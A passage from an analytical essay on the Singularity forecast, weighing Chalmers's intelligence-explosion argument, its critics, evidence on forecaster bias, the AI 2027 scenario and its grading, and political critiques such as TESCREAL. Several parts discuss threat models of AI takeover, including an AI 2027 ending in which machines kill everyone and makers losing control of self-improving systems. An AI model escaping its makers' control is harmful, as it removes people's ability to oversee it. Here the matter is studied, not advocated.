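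A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley remarked that what goes for designing machines may also go for teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and because pupils' brains have limited capacity. Engineers can give a machine more memory, but teachers can't do that for a pupil. Still, Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so it can't establish that an explosion would happen without evidence about how much each improvement in ability contributes to the next.

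The scale on which the gains are measured is also unclear. After one of Chalmers's talks, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison, and nobody has a scale that measures how much more intelligent a person is than a mouse. Chalmers concedes that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

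His solution is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument then needs an ability that amplifies itself, and he suggests programming, since a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. It also needs a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. This version is much easier to test, because people can measure how well a machine writes programs.

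A journal later published 26 responses to the paper. Chalmers counted about seven outright sceptics among them, and only three of these engaged with his premises in detail. None of the 26 responses focused on the proportionality thesis, although Chalmers thought his case might largely depend on it.

### Film plots and hypotheses

Other critics were arguing against something Chalmers had never claimed. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, had co-edited a volume in which advocates and critics of the Singularity answered one another. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), he complains that critics often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hostile computer sends robots to hunt people down, and *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity. Nearly all the serious writers he had read reject a robot uprising as a fantasy that gives machines human emotions.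 They worry about machines that are indifferent to people, as people are to the pigs they keep in cramped cages for bacon, and as hunters were to the sea mink, which they drove to extinction without setting out to do so.

According to Eden, careful accounts of the Singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity in human history. He also distinguishes accounts of artificial minds from accounts in which people enhance their own minds. Critics can accept some of these elements and reject others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step will matter more than earlier ones in cosmic history.

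Eden's distinction is a good answer to anyone who thinks that mocking killer robots refutes the forecast. It is less effective against Lanier, who mentioned *The Matrix* in 2000 but also described machines that brush people aside "as casually as humans clear a forest", which is the indifference Eden has in mind. Eden also describes artificial superintelligence as one of the greatest threats to human existence, and the enhancement of people as humanity's most magnificent transcendence. Mareš found the same pairing of ruin and paradise in his "cybercultural myth", so the pairing can remain even without the robots.

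Chalmers's argument leaves out more of the story. It requires superintelligence, but not a long history of acceleration or an unknowable future.

### The charge that the premises rest on faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that belief in the Singularity is a matter of faith. Selmer Bringsjord is an AI researcher and logician who has long argued that the human mind is more than a computer. He and Alexander Bringsjord distinguish three kinds of people who believe in important, unseen things. Rationalists believe because of a proof, empiricists because of observations, and fideists without either. The Bringsjords find no proof of the Singularity and no empirical evidence for it, and conclude that its believers are fideists. Some religious thinkers, such as Kierkegaard, have defended fideism, but the Bringsjords doubt that it deserves to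 be taken seriously in science and engineering.

This objection is stronger than pointing out that the Singularity resembles the Rapture, because it concerns the grounds for the belief. The following year the two of them and Paul Bello expanded it into a book chapter, in which they grant that the Singularity may still come.

The chapter tests Chalmers's first premise against the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows simple rules one step at a time. With enough time and memory, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but it cannot solve some problems, such as determining for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Mathematicians have defined imaginary machines that could solve this problem, because they can complete infinitely many steps and then report the result.

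If people have powers like these, AI is limited to what Turing machines can do, and building AI is an ordinary computation, then AI can never reach the human level. These assumptions may all be false, but they don't contradict one another, so Chalmers's premise isn't certain.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish that belief in the premise is faith. An engineer can't prove that a bridge will stand for fifty years, but believing it will isn't faith, because tests on steel and the record of similar bridges make it probable. In a similar spirit, Vinge replied to the chapter that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

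The more serious charge is that believers had no empirical evidence either. Chalmers had some, though it was modest. He admitted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the field had a history of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. His better than even odds by 2100 are a debatable reading of that record, but he did try to weigh it. "Fideist" much better describes someone who is certain of the 2045 date.

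In his response to Chalmers in the journal, Bringsjord went further and argued that one of the premises must be false. His reason was that ordinary machines can't create machines with the greater powers, so no series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can reach AI++. Chalmers answered that differences in intelligence don't depend on that boundary. Mice, apes and Einstein may all be on the ordinary side of it, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that side. Chalmers also replied that if human brains use some natural process that no Turing machine can compute, engineers might be able to build that process into an artificial brain.

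There is also little sign that people have such powers. A program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops would know whether this one does, and so could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. Mathematicians have worked on it for more than 250 years without success. Their failure is what we would expect if the human mind were a Turing machine, though it doesn't prove that it is one.

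William Rapaport, a computer scientist who was to write the opposing half of a debate book with Bringsjord, makes a related point in *Will AI Succeed?*. He says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted, as the proof that the halting problem is not computable is. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. This removes one obstacle to the forecast, but it doesn't supply a date or show that anyone will find the right program.

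### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

When the Bringsjords wrote, hardly anyone could observe machines helping to improve machines, but by 2026 AI companies could measure this in their own laboratories. The simplest measure is the share of the research that AI does.

A large share need not mean a large gain in speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 25 days' worth of the work and finishes it instantly. The people still need 75 days for the rest, so the project goes only about 1.33 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to save half of the time. (The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because cheap AI labour might let researchers try things they would otherwise skip.)

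A rise in the machines' share of the work is also different from rising returns. Machines could do all the research at a company while each improvement was harder to find than the last, as in the bottom row of the table. A fairly small contribution from machines could matter a great deal if it kept producing larger ones. The proportionality thesis is about how much each generation of machines adds to the next, which the share of the work doesn't measure.

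Also in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, *k* was still below 1. This is evidence against the claim that the explosion has already begun, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because the machines doing the research are changing quickly.

Even if the loops sustained themselves in programming, other abilities might not keep up. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. A machine might become far better at programming without becoming equally good at judging which questions are worth answering or whether it has answered them.

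The Bringsjords found no empirical evidence for the Singularity. Measurements of how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next would be empirical evidence for or against it.

### Lanier's technical predictions

Critics have also made forecasts, and those deserve the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's. Lanier's manifesto of 2000 contains several claims about software that readers can check against later events.

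| Lanier's claim in 2000 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| People have given no evidence that they can write software able to design its successors | Partly overtaken: people have built models that write working programs, though people still direct them |
| Faster chips won't cure software's problems without new intellectual achievements | Largely right: the progress in AI also needed new methods |
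| Software that evolves by Darwinian selection can't be relied on to write code | Right so far: the models that write code learned mainly by other methods |
| A program will certainly win the large cash prize in the yearly Turing test contest | Wrong: the contest was last held in 2019 and nobody won the main prize |
| If chips improve for another twenty or thirty years, looking after computers will occupy almost everyone alive | No sign of it, with four years left |

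The claim about successors matters most here, and it was fair in 2000. By 2026 people had built language models that could write working programs from a plain description. Writing a program to order is not the same as designing a better model, but nobody could now write that people have given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to make such software.

Lanier assumed that someone would have to write the clever program, and he mocked the idea that computers would "somehow become smart on their own" and then write their own software. Engineers instead wrote a training procedure, and the models learned to program from enormous amounts of text and code. This is closer to the idea he mocked than to his own assumption.

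Lanier's wider complaint was that software gets more troublesome as it grows, and he thought many of the causes might remain even if machines wrote the code. For example, a program had once taken about an hour to index the files on his laptop. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, the indexing took all night, partly because the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. If AI research has similar bottlenecks, faster programming alone won't produce an intelligence explosion.

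Lanier asked readers, with good reason, to judge his doubts about real computers separately from his objections to cybernetic totalism. If a machine designs its own successor next year without human help, he will have been wrong about software, but that would not show that a person is only a pattern of information or that fourteen billion years of history were leading up to the event. If the feedback dies out instead, the forecast of an explosion will have failed for an engineering reason, not because it resembles the Book of Revelation.

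## Whether stories distort the forecasters' judgement

A debunking argument against the Singularity works only if the story's appeal affects what forecasters say, which is partly an empirical question. If people choose dates that would let them live to see the event, we would expect their predictions to vary with their age. If a good plot makes a forecast feel more likely, we would expect people to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios.

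### Whether forecasters expect to be saved in time

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers, and that they expected the technology to arrive shortly before they were likely to die. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared the dates with the years the predictors would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, who described her 1993 talk in a book, the years matched for every predictor.

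Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, turned this into a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He defined the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and proposed that most favourable predictions about technology fall before it. He thought hope might not be the only cause, since people find it hard to picture the world after their own deaths and so place whatever they can picture within their lifetimes.

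Kelly's law is weaker than Maes's observation, because it requires only that the predicted date fall before the forecaster's death, not shortly before it. His evidence is also weak. Maes never wrote up her talk or kept her data, so Kelly made a new collection of predictions. About half of the forecasters in it expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. Chance could produce that result, since a fifty-year-old who picked a year at random from the next hundred would have an even chance of picking one before turning 100.

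Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger claim. They used 95 predictions of human-level AI that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would probably die. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around it, about 18 percent would have fallen that close.

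AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another check, on a later version of the same collection. If people predict the event for the end of their own lives, older people should expect a shorter wait; for example, a thirty-year-old might say fifty years and a sixty-year-old twenty. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or almost zero.

These tests covered predictions of human-level AI, whereas Maes had asked about uploading. AI Impacts points out that uploading would save a person from death much more directly, so wishful thinking might still affect predictions of when it will arrive. But a wish to live forever can't explain early dates from people who expect AI to kill them.

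Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest. Twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important and far enough away that the prediction won't fail during the predictor's career. Someone who works on fusion power could have the same bias, so it doesn't require a hope of immortality.

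Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a mistake, and both men agreed. They had misread a spreadsheet column about how people reached their predictions as one about who was an expert. Kurzweil and Good each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. The mistake doesn't affect the test of lifespans, which didn't use that column. Armstrong then sorted the predictors again.

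| Group | Expect AI in 10 to 25 years | Expect it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the people trying to build human-level AI were clearly the most optimistic. They may know more than the others, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also reports that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. So anyone who learns about AI from published forecasts hears mostly from people who expect human-level AI soon, even if every forecaster is careful and honest.

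### Ten likely steps can make an unlikely story

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, because the detail must then come true as well. But the detail can make the prediction more like what people expect, and then they often judge it more probable.

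In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

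The forecasters in this experiment may have a partial excuse. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group may not have thought of. If so, the detailed scenario reminded people of a real possibility, and the first group made the mistake by giving too low a figure.

The people who bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones are harder to excuse. They could bet that red-green-red-red-red would appear somewhere in twenty rolls, or bet on the same sequence with an extra green in front. About 65 percent chose the longer sequence, probably because it contained more green, even though every set of rolls that contains it also contains the shorter one.

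The effect grows with the length of a story. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. With twenty such steps, it is about 12 percent. A reader who finds each step convincing may think the whole story is about 90 percent likely. Chalmers's argument is less exposed to this problem because it has only three premises.

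Advocates reply that multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if every step is necessary. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this reply about machines that can do science and engineering. Such a machine might outdo people because it thinks faster, is better at mathematics or can be given more computing power, and any one of these advantages could be enough.

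If there are five independent routes to an outcome and each has a 20 percent chance, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The outcome then has about a 67 percent chance. Three independent stories that are each 35 percent likely would give about a 73 percent chance that at least one comes true.

The routes have to be independent, though. If all five rely on machine learning continuing to improve, and there is a 50 percent chance that it will, their combined probability can't exceed 50 percent. MIRI's reply also covers only the part of the story in which a machine overtakes people once somebody has built it. It doesn't show that anyone will build the machine or that its makers will lose control of it.

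Critics can misuse the arithmetic too. They can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if they forget that success at one step often makes the next more likely.

### The same warning from an advocate

Some believers in the Singularity have noticed how persuasive a good story can be, although some critics write as if none had. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) used the Poland experiment to warn his readers against futurists. He told them to be alarmed by the word "and", and to ask how anyone could know each detail. His example was a prediction of a war fought with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to obey an arms control agreement. He asked how the futurist knew that it would be China.

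In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published a month later, he argued that even the most careful science fiction isn't an attempt at forecasting, because "stories don't use probability distributions". A novelist has to decide what weapon the hero is carrying, while a forecaster can give one possibility a 30 percent chance and another 20 percent.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had made this mistake himself. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone suggested that Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, and cited a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a connection but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities as if they were real.

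Fiction can also make people underestimate a danger. The same essay quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun. Bostrom thought such an extinction might be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes defeat. A taste for good plots would lead people to expect a long struggle that they could win.

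Yudkowsky taught the conjunction fallacy at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called it a ridiculous example because "plausible does not mean probable". That is true, but the forecasters in the Poland experiment had given probabilities.

### A forecast written as a story

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which tells the future of AI as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year, while a Chinese rival called DeepCent tries to catch up. Readers can choose between two endings, and in one of them the machines kill everyone. The story includes the kind of detail that Yudkowsky had warned about, such as China's involvement.

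In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is useful even if it is unlikely. He and his colleagues had tried to make the AI 2027 scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail.

They could also point to a scenario for the years up to 2026 that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it was almost entirely right, though American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022 rather than 2024 and a predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. This is some evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts well. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers mostly hear about the ones whose forecasts came true.

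A scenario with dates and numbers has the advantage that people can check it. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first year of the story with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
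| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score started at 72 percent and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Epoch AI has since rated that test as flawed, which makes the miss harder to interpret. For METR's time horizons, the result depends on which forecast is used. Progress was slightly faster than the forecasters' model implied, but only 66 percent as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

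Overall, the authors estimated that progress on the measures they could count had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher figure, 75 percent, but they rejected it because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Since they used the lower figure, they can't fairly be accused of choosing the more flattering method.

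At 65 percent of the pace, the period between the full automation of programming and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's personal median date for the full automation of programming was later still, at 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A reader who remembers only the title, *AI 2027*, would think they both expected it in 2027.

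AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. It explained that the original estimate had been too high because the scenario came out before METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. But in a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author reported that revenue was even further ahead of the forecast than at the time of the grading.

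The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the whole scenario "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. This is a fair way to disagree, since it too gives readers a date on which to check. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raises another objection. The story makes many claims about whether its machines share their makers' aims, but the reader points out that nobody can yet grade these claims like a test score.

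A more serious problem is that the grading covers only the opening of the story. Someone who expects AI companies to grow quickly but never expects a superintelligence could have made similar predictions about revenue and test scores in 2025, so the forecasters' success adds little to the probability of the ending. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* gives a similar example, in which a futurist claims that universes reproduce, and that they do so through black holes that advanced civilisations manufacture. He warns that evidence that universes reproduce would support only the first claim.

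### How far current forecasts differ

Forecasters who have all heard the Singularity story don't even roughly agree on dates, which suggests that the story alone doesn't determine their forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has questions about two different events.

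| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Its dates also assume that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the implied overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 percent. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so the site may attract people who already expect AI soon.

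The forecast dates have moved in both directions. In 2020, Metaculus users put general AI several decades away, and their date has since moved much earlier. During 2025, *AI 2027* moved its date later. Judging by recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts for 2025 also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey that AI Futures Project cites expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. If a shared story about runaway progress had distorted their judgement, both forecasts should have been too high.

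Beliefs about how the story ends may still affect short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected them later. The two forecasts don't have to go together, since someone could expect very high scores and still think the tests reveal little about general intelligence. People may have expected rapid progress on the tests and concluded that human-level machines were close, or they may have already believed the machines were close and adjusted their other forecasts to fit.

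### Why rebuttals may spread less than the story

Stories could also distort public opinion without affecting any forecaster's judgement, if people repeat the exciting forecasts and ignore the others. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, makes this argument in *Data Science at the Singularity*, written in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. He thought the "AI Singularity" was the wrong explanation for the speed of recent progress.

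His own explanation was that researchers had learned to share their work with almost no effort. They put their data online, publish code that others can run immediately, and compete on public tests with ranked results. A good idea can therefore spread through a field within days, and thousands of people can try to improve it. He admitted that data science has "no PR agency", but expected more people to accept his explanation over time.

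Donoho was less hopeful about rebuttals of the Singularity story. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had spent years preparing the public for it, and few people had publicly pointed out how vague the steps leading to disaster were. Donoho thought such criticism would have been correct but would never have been as compelling as the story or spread as well in the media.

A small difference in appeal could greatly change how many people hear the story. If each person who hears it tells 1.2 others, and each person who hears a rebuttal tells one other, then after ten rounds the story will reach about six times as many new people as the rebuttal, whichever is true. But Donoho didn't measure how either spread, and a rebuttal isn't more likely to be right just because fewer people have heard it.

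Some later events don't fit Donoho's own explanation of the progress well. He criticised the big laboratories for keeping their data and models secret, and he thought the advantage they gained from their size would probably be temporary. He also thought that spending far more on computing power was unlikely to pay off in the next decade as it had in the last. But companies that keep much of their work secret built the leading systems of 2026, and Epoch AI measured faster progress after April 2024 than before. Donoho may have been right about costs in one respect, since AI Futures Project guessed in early 2026 that nobody had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

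His explanation is also compatible with an intelligence explosion. If research speeds up when anyone can rerun an experiment with a single command and score the result automatically, AI systems that write and run code are well placed to do that research.

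## What believing the story does to choices and responsibility

Even an unbiased forecast can change what people do once they believe it. At the end of his manifesto, Lanier called treating technology as if it were autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". He also wrote that there is no difference between machine autonomy and "the abdication of human responsibility". He worried that believers would help bring about a future that nobody felt responsible for.

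### How a prediction can make itself true

A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people believe it, as when customers hear a rumour that their bank will fail and cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Moore's law is one good example from technology. As the philosopher Nordmann points out in *If and Then* (2007), the computer industry used it as a roadmap, so the prediction helped to produce the progress it described.

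Something similar could happen if two companies were deciding whether to build a dangerous machine. Each values the result at 10 if both wait, 8 if it builds alone, 4 if both build, and 0 if only its rival builds.

| Chance that the rival builds | Expected value of waiting | Expected value of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 7.2 | Wait |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | Build |
| 80% | 2 | 4.8 | Build |

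Building becomes the better choice once the chance passes one third. If both companies have heard that somebody is bound to build the machine, both will build it, even though each would prefer that neither did.

But suppose being the only company to build is worth 12. Then each company does better by building, no matter what it expects its rival to do, and the prophecy makes no difference. So a critic who blames the story for a race has to show that the companies would have held back if they had expected their rivals to do the same.

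Lanier's own examples are smaller. He noticed that Americans borrowed money they didn't need because the programs that set credit ratings rewarded it. He thought people were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart. A machine could pass the Turing test in the same way, if the human judge got worse. He also blamed belief in AI for the features in Microsoft Word that guess what a user wants to type. These examples show people giving way to bad software, but they don't show that belief in the Singularity is the reason, since banks also use credit scores because they are cheap.

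Lanier's remark about machine autonomy goes too far. He thought humans would stay in control in all the likely scenarios, partly because he expected software to stay bad. If he was wrong, the makers of autonomous machines would still be responsible for what the machines do, just as someone who lights a fire is responsible for the houses it burns, even after nobody can put it out. So someone can predict autonomous machines and still hold their makers to account.

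A belief in autonomous technology also doesn't settle what the believer will do. Segerstrale, in *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature*, notes that people can combine it with either optimism or pessimism. Someone who expects superhuman machines might resign themselves and give up trying to influence them. Others might hurry to build them first, as in the example of the two companies, or try to make them safer or stop them. Lanier's phrase about abdication fits resignation best and hardly fits precaution. It also fits haste when people excuse it by saying that the machines are coming anyway.

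### When "if" becomes "then"

Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but he described a habit that is also common in discussions of AI. A speaker begins with a possible technology ("if people could live for ever"), moves to a consequence that seems to need attention now, and ends up treating the possibility as something everyone must prepare for. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

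His clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could abolish death from old age, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, so a question about a hypothetical treatment becomes a duty to fund laboratories now.

Nordmann objects that people waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. In his view, ethicists who debated machines that read thoughts were neglecting deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in a patient's brain can already change movement and mood. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, instead of calling for an ethics of life under water.

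One of Nordmann's examples has since become a test of his scepticism. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. According to the minutes of a workshop, the speed might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to a speech-like communication of thought.

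In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through implants in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The workshop's date was too early, but anyone who had dismissed the idea as incredible would have been more wrong. Nordmann was right about the mechanism, because the system decoded her attempts to move her speech muscles, not her thoughts.

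The scarcity argument also leaves out how bad the outcome would be. A danger with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill ten thousand. Nordmann could fairly ask where the 1 percent came from. Still, if people wait for a technology to arrive before discussing it, it may by then be too hard to change. Grunwald, who studies how societies assess technology, accepts that speculation has a place, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't present it as applied ethics.

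In a brief discussion of AI, Nordmann compared a 2006 argument by Nick Bostrom to creationists' demand that biologists provide absolute proof. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could turn out to be false. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, not to teach it as fact.

Nordmann says a vision of the future deserves scrutiny, whether or not it is plausible, if it underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. Superintelligence now meets that standard, since Altman described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Under Nordmann's standard, then, people can ask what that research is for, who agreed to it and what it displaces without first deciding when superintelligence will arrive.

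### The political version

Other critics think the story both distracts people and gives powerful companies an excuse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or the settlement of space. The last three are about reasoning well, doing the most good, and giving great weight to the distant future.

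In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They say that the old prejudices persist and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". DAIR's web page for the paper mocks chief executives for announcing that the technology will bring utopia "any day now".

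They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead, partly for a practical reason. A hospital can test a program that reads X-rays against thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but nobody can list everything a general system might do. This is a good argument about testing, though a narrow task isn't always a safe one, since designing viruses is also a well-defined task.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, written for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan replies that the label treats people who disagree as if they shared one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Brennan accepts that they share some assumptions, such as that the future will soon get very strange, but Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions about voting and free speech without being one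 party.

Andreessen argues for haste and Yudkowsky for precaution, so one can't predict from the label how belief affects behaviour. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

Brennan says the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But an example in the same essay suggests that it does. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction, and writes that, given this estimate, most people should give climate change somewhat more priority, while longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The probability is the same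 for both groups, so the difference must come from their philosophy.

An idea's roots in eugenics don't show that its forecasts are false, for the same reason that religious roots don't. The charge about accountability is better because people can check it. If a company uses talk of safety to avoid accountability, it should be reluctant to let outsiders inspect its work.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist, made a similar case for general readers in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires' plans for space colonies, immortality and superintelligence have little scientific support and distract from problems such as climate change. The publisher, in its description on BookBrowse, traces the plans to "shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience". Karpf, in *Book Review*, praises the book as "a serious treatment of unserious ideas".

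Notes on Becker's book, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *More Everything Forever*, describe it as broadly representative of a "now familiar leftist critique". That label identifies Becker's position but doesn't answer his argument, just as "geek religion" doesn't answer Yudkowsky's. Brennan's reply to Torres is a stronger objection. Whether fear of AI diverts effort from climate change depends on how dangerous AI is, and the impracticality of a city on Mars has no bearing on that.

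Becker also reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Atlantic*. Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* gives the review's title as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which suggests that people who warn of extinction are helping the companies they criticise. They might be helping if investors hear "this could kill everyone" as "this is extremely powerful". But Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for a worldwide halt, and a company would lose far more from a halt than it gained from the publicity.

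### A future without a turning point

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a different account of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it and its effects will take decades to spread. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in the laboratory from adoption outside it. Researchers may improve a method quickly, but somebody then has to turn it into a product, and hospitals, banks and factories have to change how they work before they benefit. When electricity arrived, factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar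 delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also reject the idea that AI itself will determine its future.

This account also has a plot, in which a powerful invention arrives, people expect everything to change at once, and institutions slowly absorb it. It lacks the Singularity's turning point and final age, but it could still mislead. Readers who like being told that history is repeating itself may not ask whether this case is different. For example, AI might do research on better AI, which electric motors could not do for electric motors.

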